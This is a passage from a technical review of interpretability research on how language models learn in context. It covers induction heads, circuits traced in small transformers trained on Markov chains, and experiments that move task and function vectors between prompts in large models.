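*Belief or Circuitry?* (Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that ended in the same word, one from a walk on a grid and the other from a walk on a ring. The researchers copied the final position's residual stream from the first prompt's run into the second's. At layer 30 of 32, this moved the model's preference between the two graphs 98.7% of the way to its preference on the first prompt. But by that layer the residual stream also contains whatever the induction heads have copied from the first prompt, so this would happen under either explanation.

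In their other, more informative intervention, they added the average difference between grid and ring activations, calculated from separate prompts, which moved the preference 45% of the way. Random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels had almost no effect. The intervention worked much less well for neighbours whose connection to the current word had not appeared in the prompt, where knowledge of the whole graph would help most. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that the model uses both copying and some representation of the graph.

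### Using the grid for something else

A model that has learned a map of the grid should be able to use it for other tasks. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation inert in a given context if it can be decoded but plays no causal role in the model's response. They tested three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B, all of which developed the expected geometry.

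The models reliably continued the walk with a valid word when it was at the start of their own response, but struggled when it was in the user's message, where a few formatting tokens separated the last word from the answer. The geometry was about equally good in both cases. An induction circuit would have this weakness because it looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current token, which in the second case is a formatting token.

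In a harder task, the prompt contained a walk followed by examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two steps below it on the grid. The best accuracy on the 4×4 grid was about 40%. For a rule of one step, picking any word that had appeared next to the given word in the walk would score 33%. When the prompt stated the coordinates of every word, some models exceeded 75%, so difficulty with the rule can't fully explain the low accuracy. The geometry was less clear in the activations for the examples than in those for the walk.

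GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason at length before answering, did better with words arranged in a line, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. Newer models may well do better. Lepori and colleagues didn't intervene on the representations, so their evidence that the models don't use them is that the models fail at tasks where a map would help.

Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, found a similar mismatch with ordinary few-shot prompts. They measured how straight a path Gemma 2's activations followed from token to token. Changes in straightness did not correlate with whether the model could solve the task.

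### Representations that do affect the answer

Other representations formed from the prompt do affect the model's behavior. Arditi cites *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) as showing that examples in a prompt can override a word's usual meaning and thereby change what the model does.

In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) gave models a new order for the days of the week and asked which day followed a given one. They then replaced the activation for the day in the question with that of another day. In the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model, the answer always became the day after the inserted one in the new order, which would happen 14% of the time by chance. When the prompt used the normal order, the same swap produced the normal next day. The effect was less consistent in the smaller models.

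The activations also formed a ring in the new order. But as David and Fomin acknowledge, the swap shows that the model uses the identity of the day, not that the ring determines the answer. Since the prompt spelled out the order, the model could have found the inserted day in the list and copied the next one.

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tried to test whether a model uses the shape of its representations. They moved Llama's activations from one weekday to another, either in a straight line or along a curve fitted through the intermediate days. Along the curve, the model's answer passed through those days in order, while along the straight line it jumped between days that weren't adjacent. They report that their findings extend to graphs learned from the prompt. However, the curve goes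 through the average activation for each day, so we would expect each day to appear as an answer along the way even if the model didn't use the distances between them.

The most convincing evidence comes from *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026), because the intervention uses a vector taken from other prompts. Each prompt lists facts such as "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", then asks about one of them. Zhou measured how the activation at the end of the prompt changes when the question switches from the first fact to the second, and averaged this change over many lists. Adding the average to the activation for a question about Petra in a new list should make the model answer "amaranth". The vector can't contain that word, since the other lists had different names and foods, so it can only indicate which fact to read.

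With four facts per list, the vector for the intended fact produced the right answer in 84.1% of cases in Qwen2.5-7B, 53.9% in Gemma-3-4B and 36.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random vectors of the same length almost never did. Replacing the whole activation with the one for the intended question worked in over 90% of cases in all three models. The shared vector therefore captures only part of what the model uses to find a fact, especially in Llama.

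## Circuits traced in small models

Zhou's vector is one quantity that a model uses to find a fact. A circuit description also specifies which components write such a quantity, which read it and what they compute from it. Researchers have come closest to specifying all of this in transformers with two to four layers, where they can test heads or connections one by one.

### Induction heads as an explanation

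Elhage and colleagues found the induction circuit in 2021, in a two-layer model with attention heads but no feedforward layers. The heads' attention patterns suggested how the circuit worked, and the researchers checked this against the weights. The circuit requires the later head to match a token with earlier copies of itself and to raise the probability of whatever token it attends to. Each requirement can be tested on a matrix that maps tokens to tokens. If the matrix roughly maps tokens to themselves, it should have mostly positive eigenvalues (factors by which it stretches certain vectors without turning them). In all the induction heads, both matrices scored near the top for positive eigenvalues. Elhage and colleagues regard this as strong evidence but not proof, since a matrix can have positive eigenvalues and still lower the probability of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

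In March 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. They defined an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens, because tracing the weights of large models was too hard. They followed 34 models through training and measured in-context learning by how much lower the loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same window. Neither change occurred in one-layer models.

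The coincidence in time could have a common cause. Olsson and colleagues suggest that models might learn in this window to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms. They therefore changed the architecture so that each key is a mixture of the current token's key and the previous token's:

$$k_j \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \bigl(1-\sigma(\alpha)\bigr)\,k_{j-1}$$

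Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With this change, a single layer can match the current token with the token before an earlier position. One-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. Since a one-layer model cannot combine layers, this counts against the common cause explanation, at least for small models.

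The most direct evidence comes from ablation. When Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning disappeared. They did not run ablations on their full-scale models, and they point out that the mechanism could change later in training while the difference in loss stays at 0.4.

### Four predictors in one network

Exact copying works poorly when the same token has had several different successors. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) studies this case with Markov chains, random sequences in which the next state depends only on the current one. During training, the transformers at first gave every state the same probability, then used how often each state appeared in the prompt, and then switched abruptly to using how often each state had followed the current one.

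In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Cole Gibson, Wenping Cui and Gautam Reddy trace the circuits behind such changes. Their paper is the fullest account so far of how a small transformer learns in context. They drew $K$ random chains with 10 states each and trained a two-layer transformer on sequences of up to 256 states, with each sequence generated by one of the chains. Each transformer layer had attention and a feedforward network, and the residual stream contained 64 numbers per position.

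They compared the network's outputs with four Bayesian predictors. Two of them generalise, which means that they use only the sequence in the prompt. Suppose the prompt has 100 states and ends in state 4. State 7 occurs 12 times overall, and it followed six of the ten earlier occurrences of state 4. The predictor 1-Gen uses only the overall frequency, and 2-Gen uses what followed the current state:

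$$\text{1-Gen: } \frac{12+1}{100+10} = 0.12 \qquad\qquad \text{2-Gen: } \frac{6+1}{10+10} = 0.35$$

The added 1 and 10 come from the prior, which treats all sets of transition probabilities as equally likely. The other two predictors, 1-Mem and 2-Mem, use the $K$ training chains. They identify the chain that probably produced the prompt, 1-Mem from single states and 2-Mem from pairs of neighbouring states, and predict with that chain's transition probabilities. 2-Mem fails on new chains, but with 128 training chains it is close to its best performance after about 100 states, while 2-Gen needs about 10,000 to perform comparably.

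Across values of $K$ and stages of training, the network's outputs were nearly always close to one of these four. This part of the study resembles the output comparisons described earlier, including the one by Wurgaft and colleagues.

Gibson and colleagues then measured how much the first attention layer attends to the previous state, how much the second attends to states that followed earlier copies of the current one, and how many positions each layer spreads its attention over. These measures changed at the same points as the outputs, but they can't distinguish 1-Gen from 1-Mem, because in both the first layer averages over the whole sequence.

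To find the full circuits, the researchers divided the network into 23 connections between its components. For each connection, they replaced the vector sent along it with its average over 512 sequences and recorded how much the forecast changed. They kept the connections with the largest effects, cut all the others at once, and corrected the result by adding or removing individual connections.

| Circuit | First attention layer | Second attention layer | Feedforward layers |
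|---|---|---|---|
| 1-Gen | Averages all states | Not needed | The first turns the average into a forecast |
| 1-Mem | Averages all states | Minor role | Both combine the average with the current state |
| 2-Gen | Reads the previous state | Finds what followed the current state | The first encodes pairs, the second produces the forecast |
| 2-Mem | Reads the previous state | Averages all encoded pairs | The first encodes pairs, the second looks up the chain's probabilities |

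The corrected circuits kept much of the networks' performance. Removing any further connection made the forecasts worse, and adding one helped little.

### Looking up and pooling

The 2-Gen circuit is a statistical induction head, a term from Edelman and colleagues. It works like the induction circuit described earlier but averages over all the matches. In the example, the second layer attends to the ten positions whose previous state was 4 and averages the states there. Six of the ten are state 7, so state 7 gets a share of 0.6, which the second feedforward layer can adjust to 0.35. According to *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026), heads whose matching is less sharp also include partial matches, which smooths the estimate.

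The traced circuit differs from the textbook version only in that the second layer's queries, keys and values came mainly from the first feedforward layer. An induction head can work without a feedforward layer, so a researcher who had confirmed only the attention pattern would have missed that layer's role.

The 2-Mem circuit works differently. The first attention and feedforward layers turn each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$. The second attention layer averages these vectors over the whole sequence, and the second feedforward layer, $\psi$, combines the average with the current state to produce the forecast:

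$$\varphi_n = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \lambda(s_{i-1},s_i), \qquad \hat\pi_n = \psi(s_n,\varphi_n)$$

Gibson and colleagues call $\varphi_n$ a task vector, because it identifies the chain.

The pair vectors can't be linear in the two states. The repeating sequences ABAB… and AABB… contain A and B equally often, so if $\lambda$ added a vector for the previous state to one for the current state, its average would be the same for both sequences. If one entry of $\lambda$ is instead 1 when the two states are equal and 0 otherwise, that entry averages 0 for the first sequence and 0.5 for the second. Attention alone can only add such vectors, so the circuit needs a feedforward layer before the averaging.

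Gibson and colleagues tested this account with activation patching. They ran the network on a sequence from chain A but replaced the output of the second attention layer with its output on a sequence from chain B. The network then predicted the next state using chain B's probabilities for the current state of the sequence from A. For example, if 7 usually follows 4 in chain A but 2 usually follows 4 in chain B, the patched network would predict 2 after a 4. The decoder therefore takes the identity of the chain from the second attention layer's output and the current state from elsewhere, as the equation requires.

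The vector could record the probability of each training chain, which would identify the chain directly, or the frequencies of pairs, from which the decoder would infer the chain. Gibson and colleagues trained linear probes for both quantities. A vector built to hold one quantity also contains much information about the other, so they built comparison vectors that held each quantity and measured how well probes could read the other from them. Probes did better on the network's vectors than on the comparison vectors only when reading the identity of the chain, and only when $K$ was small enough relative to the size of the residual stream. This control removes much of the ambiguity of ordinary probing, and the patching experiment separately shows that the network uses the vector.

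With 64 or 128 chains, the small circuit no longer accounts for most of the behaviour, and recovering the network's performance required many more connections. Swapping the task vector still worked, so the general description probably holds.

### Which circuit forms

Every network began with 1-Gen. With fewer than about 94 chains, a threshold the researchers call $K_1^*$, a network went on to 1-Mem and then gradually to 2-Mem. Above the threshold, it switched suddenly to 2-Gen. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on chance. When the researchers trained 64 networks on the same 94 chains with different starting weights, some formed an induction head early and others never did.

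Gibson and colleagues explain this threshold as a race between two developing circuits. If the forecast is a weighted average of the circuits' predictions, each circuit's gradient is multiplied by its weight, so a circuit with a weight of 0.1 receives a tenth of the gradient it would get alone. The circuit that becomes useful sooner gains weight and slows the other's development, even if the other would eventually predict better. More chains slow memorisation but not the formation of an induction head, so with enough chains the induction head becomes useful first.

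They tested this by changing how fast each competing mechanism is learned. When they cut the gradient for attention to the previous state to a tenth, without changing what the network computes, $K_1^*$ roughly doubled. When they gave the second feedforward layer the identity of the chain, which speeds up memorisation, $K_1^*$ rose about tenfold. Reducing the gradient doesn't change the losses or complexities of the ideal predictors, so the trade-off that Wurgaft and colleagues describe would not by itself predict the doubling.

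They also explain why 2-Gen appears abruptly. In a simplified model with eight parameters besides its position biases, two quantities matter: $\delta$, the strength of the first layer's attention to the previous state, and $\beta$, the strength of the second layer's matching. Neither helps much without the other, so the loss stays nearly flat until both are large. Small regularities in the data make both grow. One is that a random chain is in the same state as two steps earlier with an average probability of 0.108, slightly more than the 0.1 expected by chance, which makes the previous state a little more informative than others. As the researchers predicted, removing this regularity made $\delta$ grow with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it. However, their formula for how the transition time depends on sequence length failed for networks with rotary position encoding,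 which the main network uses.

Above $K_1^*$, a network with an induction head can still replace it with 2-Mem after enough training. 2-Mem has a lower training loss but does worse on new chains. The delay before this replacement grows roughly as $(K_2^*-K)^{-2}$, where $K_2^*$ is a second threshold of about 7,000 chains. Going from 3,500 chains to 5,250 halves the distance to the threshold, which should quadruple the delay. Above $K_2^*$, the network should keep its induction head indefinitely. The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, and a second extrapolation, based on the share of chains that networks memorise, gives about 5,000.

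This upper threshold probably reflects limited capacity. In a reduced version of the 2-Mem circuit, removing a hidden layer from the decoder lowered the threshold about tenfold, while changing the encoder's depth had almost no effect. Storing thousands of transition tables and retrieving the right one is evidently harder than telling the chains apart.

### Two routes to the same optimum

The result most relevant to equivalence comes from the same reduced circuit, which averages over all pairs and can't select positions, so it can't form an induction head. Yet when Gibson and colleagues trained it on enough different chains, its loss approached that of 2-Gen on both training chains and new ones. The task vector needed at least about 100 entries, enough for one number per possible transition between 10 states. The full transformer also reached 2-Gen's loss this way when the researchers forced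 its second attention layer to weight all positions equally and gave it a residual stream of about 100 numbers.

Two different circuits can therefore implement the best generalising predictor. In the example with state 4, both would assign state 7 a probability of about 0.35. The induction head selects the ten relevant positions. The pooling circuit summarises the entire sequence in one vector, and its decoder then extracts the row for state 4. We can't determine which circuit a network uses from how closely its predictions match 2-Gen.

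Looking at the second layer's attention would distinguish an induction circuit from a pooling circuit, and so would a version of the patching experiment. This version copies the second-layer attention output from a chain B sequence that ends in state 9 into the run on a sequence that ends in state 4. In an induction circuit, the copied output already contains the prediction for what follows 9, so the network should return that prediction. In a pooling circuit, the output describes chain B as a whole, so the network should predict what follows 4 in chain B.

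So far the evidence for the pooling route comes from networks that could not form an induction head. In the unrestricted network, whose residual stream is too small to hold a full table of transitions, 2-Gen coincided with an induction head. It is unclear which route a wider network would take if both were available.

### Several mechanisms at once

In the Markov task, one circuit usually dominates at a time. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that needs several. The network is a four-layer transformer with eight heads per layer, trained on facts such as "ab=c", where the letters stand for elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements, such as the hours on a clock under addition. The letters change meaning with every prompt, so the network can't store a fixed meaning for any of them.

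Todd and colleagues proposed five ways to answer a question such as "ac=". The network could copy the answer if the same fact appeared earlier, or copy it from "ca=", which works in groups where order doesn't matter. If it had identified c as the identity, the element that changes nothing, it could answer "a". It could also eliminate answers, because no answer can occur twice in a row of the group's table. In a group of three elements with "aa=b" and "ab=c", only a is left for "ac". Finally, it could chain several facts.

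They wrote a program for each method and ran the five programs in this order on prompts where neither kind of copying was possible. On average across prompt lengths, the remaining three methods solved 84.7% of the questions, and the network answered 87.3% correctly. This close match overstates how much the methods explain. Chaining accounts for 16.9 of the 84.7 points, but the network was right only about 60% of the time on prompts designed to require it. If that rate held here, the unexplained part would be about 9 points instead of 2.6.

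Interventions gave clearer results. Copying one head's output from a prompt containing the answer into a prompt without it raised the probability of that answer by 0.91 on average, while no other head raised it by more than 0.08. The same head also copied from reversed facts, with an effect of 0.48. More than 97% of the time, it raised the probability of the token it attended to, even when that token was the wrong answer. It ignored the reversed fact when the exact fact was present. Deleting the exact fact to test for copying might therefore not change the answer, because the head would copy from the reversed fact instead.

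For questions that involve the identity, another head raises the probability of both letters in the question, and the copying head lowers the identity's probability, leaving only the correct letter. When the researchers moved the activations of an ordinary question along the direction that separates identity questions from others, the network gave both letters similarly high probabilities. Adding a false fact that made one of them look like the identity then suppressed that letter, as the account predicts.

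For elimination, they looked for a part of the activations that stores which letters belong to the group. They fitted a 16-dimensional subspace so that swapping it between prompts would produce the answer implied by one prompt's group and the other prompt's eliminations. The swap worked 99.8% of the time. This is weaker evidence than the result for the copying head, because they optimised the subspace to make the swap succeed. Still, such a small subspace probably couldn't do this if the network didn't separate group membership from eliminations at all.

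### Strategies that compete and share parts

A component can also keep the same function while the strategy it is part of changes. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on images of handwritten characters. Each prompt contained two characters with their labels, then a query character of the same class as one of them. The network could learn in context by finding the matching character and copying its label, but it could also memorise the labels because each character's label stayed the same throughout training.

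To see which strategy the network used, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the prompt. Early in training, the network mostly followed the swapped labels. Later it returned the label it had memorised, but only if that label appeared in the prompt. It had learned to find the memorised label in the prompt and copy it, regardless of which character the label was next to.

The copying heads in the second layer hardly changed during this switch. When the researchers put the fully trained second layer into earlier versions of the network, these versions behaved almost as before, except for those from the very start of training. The first-layer heads changed more, as they stopped attending to the previous token and attended to their own position instead. When the researchers froze the first layer at some point in training, the network kept the strategy it had at that point. Removing the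 second-layer heads would therefore damage either strategy, so researchers could not tell from the damage which one the network was using.

Sharing parts also helped in-context learning to develop. A network trained on data that only in-context learning could solve made little progress, but it learned quickly once Singh and colleagues gave it the second layer from a network that had ended up memorising labels. In a stricter test, they took second layers from a network whose training data had never favoured in-context learning. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million training sequences still helped, while earlier and later ones did not.

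They used a simple mathematical model of this competition to predict that in-context learning would last if it solved the task as well as memorisation did. When they made matching easier by using the same image of the character in the prompt and in the query, in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model with feedforward layers, but that result is less conclusive because in-context learning fades very slowly in that model even without this change.

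### From small circuits to language models

Some of these components occur in language models. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports heads with high induction scores in all eight small open models it examines, and removing the strongest one reduces copying. But removing the feedforward layer at the same depth does about as much damage or more (in Pythia-70m, 2.16 for the layer and 1.41 for the head on the study's measure). This fits the important role of feedforward layers in the Markov circuits and suggests that the attention-only account of Elhage and colleagues may be incomplete for ordinary transformers.

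Researchers have also begun to run the ablations that Olsson and colleagues lacked. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) removes up to 100 induction heads from models such as Llama-3.1-8B. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) finds that removing induction heads mainly hurts the prediction of later tokens, while few-shot accuracy depends more on other heads.

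The translation prompt is probably closer to 2-Mem than to an induction head, since the model has to identify the task and then retrieve a stored answer for "chien". Gibson and colleagues suggest that large models may work in a similar way, with early layers gathering evidence from the examples and later layers decoding it. They acknowledge that nobody has yet found the circuit that builds such task representations in a language model.

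The thresholds and the clean division into four predictors are unlikely to carry over to language models trained on ordinary text. Such text has no fixed list of $K$ equally likely tasks, and no one can write down the ideal forecast for the next word. Testing connections one at a time is also hard to scale. It is quick for 23 connections, but a language model with thousands of heads has far more, and when a researcher removes one mechanism, others may compensate for it. Even in the two-layer network, the small 2-Mem circuit was no longer sufficient once there were 64 chains to remember.

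## Interventions on large language models

Studies of pretrained language models rarely try to identify a full circuit. Most look for a single signal, an internal state that represents which task the examples define, and test whether the model uses it by moving, removing or editing it. Such tests can establish the signal's location, its content and the procedure by which the model computes it from the examples. Claims about location and content belong to the fifth step on the ladder of claims, that a model uses a given intermediate result. The claim that a model performs gradient descent or Bayesian inference is about the procedure.

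### Moving a task between prompts

In the translation prompt, the model predicts "dog" from the residual stream at the last arrow. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether one state of that stream can replace all the examples. Applied to our prompt, their method has three steps:

1. Put another French word in place of "chien" and run the model on the result, for example "maison → house, chat → cat, livre → book, pomme →".
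2. Save the residual stream at the last arrow after a middle layer. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on "chien →" alone, and overwrite the residual stream at the arrow with the saved vector after the same layer.

If the model now answers "dog", the vector must have supplied the task, not the answer, because the run that produced the vector never contained "chien".

On 18 tasks, including translation, forming plurals and naming capital cities, this procedure kept about 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting in models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights. Without examples or a vector, the models kept only 10 to 20%. Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector for one task into a prompt with examples of another. When the examples showed the next letter of the alphabet and the vector came from capitalisation prompts, the model capitalised the letter 77% of the time.

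In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that supply this information. They averaged each head's output at the last token over many prompts for the same task. They then gave the model prompts with shuffled labels, such as "maison → cat, chat → book", and replaced one head's output with its average. A head's score is the resulting increase in the probability of the right answer, so a rise from 0.10 to 0.18 gives a score of 0.08 for that prompt. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads (10 of 448 in GPT-J).

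Todd and colleagues added their vector to the residual stream, whereas Hendel and colleagues overwrote the stream with theirs. When no examples were given, adding the vector about a third of the way through the network raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%. In the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the models answered correctly with ten examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase such as 'The word "x" means', the antonym vector raised the share of answers containing the antonym from 1.5% to 55.2%. Adding a vector in the late layers had little effect, which suggests that later layers have to compute the answer from it.

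These experiments show where the task vector is located and that its content is specific to the task. They do not show how the model forms the vector, as Hendel and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations. The vector could select a task that the model learned in pretraining, or it could encode a rule that the model inferred from the examples. Gibson and colleagues could trace the layers that built the task vector in the small Markov network described earlier.

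### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with the heads that supply function vectors. They used 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They ranked every head by its induction behaviour on repeated random tokens, and again by Todd and colleagues' function-vector score. The top 2% of heads in the two rankings did not overlap in seven models, and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the other five. But the two scores were related, as function-vector heads in most models were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction.

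Removing the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors, which can distort the results of an ablation. Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of between 1% and 20% of the heads with their averages and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. Removing induction heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads. They then repeated the test but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, about 20 of the 1,024 heads in the largest models. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads then did about as little damage as removing random ones. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably, and the gap between the effects of removing the two kinds of head widened with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally.

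The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because researchers select them for their effect on answers to few-shot prompts but select induction heads for an attention pattern on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this bias by scoring the heads on 26 tasks and testing them on different tasks.

They also repeated the ablations using Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. By this measure, removing induction heads had the larger effect in models with more than 345 million weights, although the difference shrank with scale. Induction heads can therefore matter for predicting long texts in a model that hardly needs them for few-shot tasks.

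Induction heads may still matter during training. In the Pythia models, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, but no induction heads began as function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism, but removing heads from a finished model can't test this.

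Their ablations show only where in the model the behaviour arises. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) goes further for one task, off-by-one addition, in which the examples show sums such as 1 + 1 = 3. It patches the paths between heads in Llama-3 8B and traces the behaviour to previous-token heads, three "function induction" heads and later "consolidation" heads. Together these heads resemble an induction circuit that passes on a function instead of a token, so the two categories of head may not be as separate as the rankings imply.

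### Adding a constant

*Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a single task. Its prompts contain five examples of adding a fixed number $k$ between 1 and 30, followed by a query. With $k = 3$, a prompt might start with "5→8#40→43" and end with "20→". The model has to infer $k$ from the examples because the query "20" gives no clue about it, whereas a query such as "chien" suggests translation even without examples.

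Llama-3-8B-instruct answered 87% of these prompts correctly. To find the heads responsible, Hu and colleagues gave each of its 1,024 heads a coefficient between 0 and 1. They optimised the coefficients so that the weighted sum of the heads' average outputs would make the model add $k$ without examples. A penalty kept most coefficients near zero, which left 33 heads. Adding the outputs of these heads to the residual stream gave 85% accuracy, compared with 31% for the 33 heads ranked highest by Todd and colleagues' score.

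Most of the 33 heads carried little information about $k$. Hu and colleagues replaced the outputs of these heads with averages over all values of $k$, which keep what the prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a number. Accuracy was 79% when only three heads, two in layer 15 and one in layer 13, still carried information about the particular $k$.

As $k$ varies, the output of each of these three heads changes almost entirely within six dimensions. Keeping only those dimensions gave 76%. After a change of axes, each dimension follows a wave as $k$ increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. A wave with period 10 has the same value for 3, 13 and 23, so it can encode the last digit but not the tens. The waves with periods 25 and 50 distinguish the tens.

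To test this reading, Hu and colleagues deleted the four dimensions with periods of 10 or less from a head's output. The model then often got the last digit wrong, which accounted for nearly all of its wrong answers. When they kept only those four dimensions, the last digit was usually right even when the full answer was wrong. These edits provide much better evidence about content than a probe would, because each one damaged the part of the answer that the account predicts. But deleting the period-2 dimension alone had little effect.

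They could also split each head's output by example. Attention adds up contributions from earlier tokens, so the part of the output inside the six-dimensional subspace is

$$P\,W_O\,r = \sum_t A_t\,\bigl(P\,W_O W_V\,x_t\bigr)$$

where $P$ projects onto the subspace and $A_t$ is the attention weight on token $t$. The largest contributions came from the answers $y_i$. In a prompt whose examples used different values of $k$, the contribution from each answer most resembled the head's usual output for $k = y_i - x_i$. The example "40→43" therefore contributes a signal for 3.

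This describes one step of the procedure, adding the signals from the examples. Hu and colleagues don't explain how the model subtracts 40 from 43, which must happen before these heads read the result, or how it adds 3 to 20, which must happen in later layers.

They also propose that later examples correct errors in the signals from earlier ones. For the strongest head, they measured the strength of the signal at each of the five answers and correlated these strengths across prompts. The negative correlations among the ten pairs of answers added up to −2.01 on average, and the positive ones to 0.27. If we scale each signal to have variance one, the variance of their total is

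$$5 + 2\,(-2.01 + 0.27) = 1.52$$

This value would be 5 if the signals were unrelated, so the total is unusually steady. Self-correction would have this effect, but other mechanisms could too. Hu and colleagues did not disturb one signal to see whether the later ones compensated.

The three heads are also only part of the mechanism. Replacing their outputs with averages in ordinary five-example prompts lowered accuracy from 87% to 43%, while removing three other heads at random almost never had a noticeable effect. The model still got nearly half as many answers right without the three heads' normal outputs. In Qwen-2.5-7B, which reads numbers digit by digit, the best three heads reached only 29%, compared with 91% for ordinary prompting, and only one of them showed the periodic pattern.

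In Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary prompting reached 64% accuracy, but inserting the output of a single head, multiplied by five, reached 95% without examples. This suggests that accuracy after insertion measures what a vector can make a model do, which can exceed what the model normally does with it.

Similar tasks may not rely on the same heads, either. Off-by-one addition also amounts to adding a constant, but *Function Induction and Task Generalization* locates the key heads for this task in layers 23 and 26 of Llama-3 8B, well after the layers that Hu and colleagues identified in the instruction-tuned version. The two studies used different methods, which may explain part of the difference.

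### How the examples combine

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. They computed a function vector for each prompt, then one for each example by letting the last token attend only to that example and the query. They then used least squares to fit the prompt's vector as a weighted sum of the example vectors.

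The weighted sums closely matched the full vectors, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925, and had most of the same effect when inserted. This is partly due to the architecture, since an attention head's output is a weighted sum over tokens. The more informative result is that the same weights, one per position in the list of examples, worked for all prompts in a batch.

In ordinary prompts, the heads mostly favoured recent examples. To test whether content also matters, Wang and colleagues mixed examples that fit only one task with twice as many that fit two. For instance, "B → B" fits both capitalising and copying, while "c → C" fits only capitalising. The heads paid more attention to the unambiguous examples. This preference disappeared when the researchers gave ambiguous examples the keys of unambiguous ones from other prompts, which shows that it came from the keys.

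The preference was weaker when Wang and colleagues blocked attention between the examples. To test how this attention improves the function vector, they ran the model with and without it, then combined the queries and keys from one run with the values from the other. Changes in the queries and keys, which determine how much the heads attend to each example, improved the function vector most consistently, especially in ambiguous prompts. Changes in the values helped less reliably.

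Of these studies, this one comes closest to describing the procedure the model follows. Its interventions show how the model weights and adds up the examples, but not how an earlier layer detects that "c → C" is more informative than "B → B".

### One position or many

*Single-Position Intervention Fails* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) reports results that seem to contradict the work on function vectors, which treats the task as something that a single position can carry. Cheng and Zhang gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct five examples of one of eight tasks. A probe could identify the task with 100% accuracy from the activation at the last token of the examples. But when they replaced that activation with an average from another task, in any of the model's 28 layers, the model never switched to that task. Replacing the activation at the first token of the query didn't work either.

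They then replaced the activations at all the example tokens at once. Doing this in layer 8, about 30% of the way through the network, made the model capitalise a word instead of repeating it in 96% of cases. Replacing only the activations at the example outputs had the same effect in 94% of cases, and replacing only those at the inputs never did.

Cheng and Zhang did not test the last token of the prompt, where Hendel, Todd and their colleagues inserted their vectors, so the failures at single positions don't contradict the earlier work. Cheng and Zhang suggest that function vectors work because averaging over prompts captures information from many positions. But Hendel and colleagues took each task vector from one prompt, so averaging can't be essential.

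The timing also fits a transfer of information to the last token. Replacing the outputs became much less effective by layer 12 and had almost no effect by layer 16. Hu and colleagues found that the same model's three most important heads for addition are in layer 14. Changing the outputs after such heads have read them is too late to affect the information the heads transfer.

In one respect the 96% is unsurprising, because replacing the activations of all the outputs in an early layer is much like replacing the outputs in the text. But over all 56 ordered pairs of tasks, the average success rate was only 16.7%, and seven pairs reached 50%. Transfer failed completely between capitalising a word and capitalising it and adding a full stop, and between giving a word's length as "5" and as "five", but it worked 90% of the time between "word word" and "word, word".

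Cheng and Zhang conclude that the model stores templates for the output and no abstract task. Their results show that the activations at these positions include information about format. But their claim that the model stores no abstract task is doubtful, since Todd and colleagues' antonym vector worked in sentences quite unlike the prompts it came from. One of the controls is also less clear-cut than the text suggests, because in the pair with the highest success rate, shuffling the inserted activations between positions still produced a transfer rate of 55%.

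### A subspace for concepts

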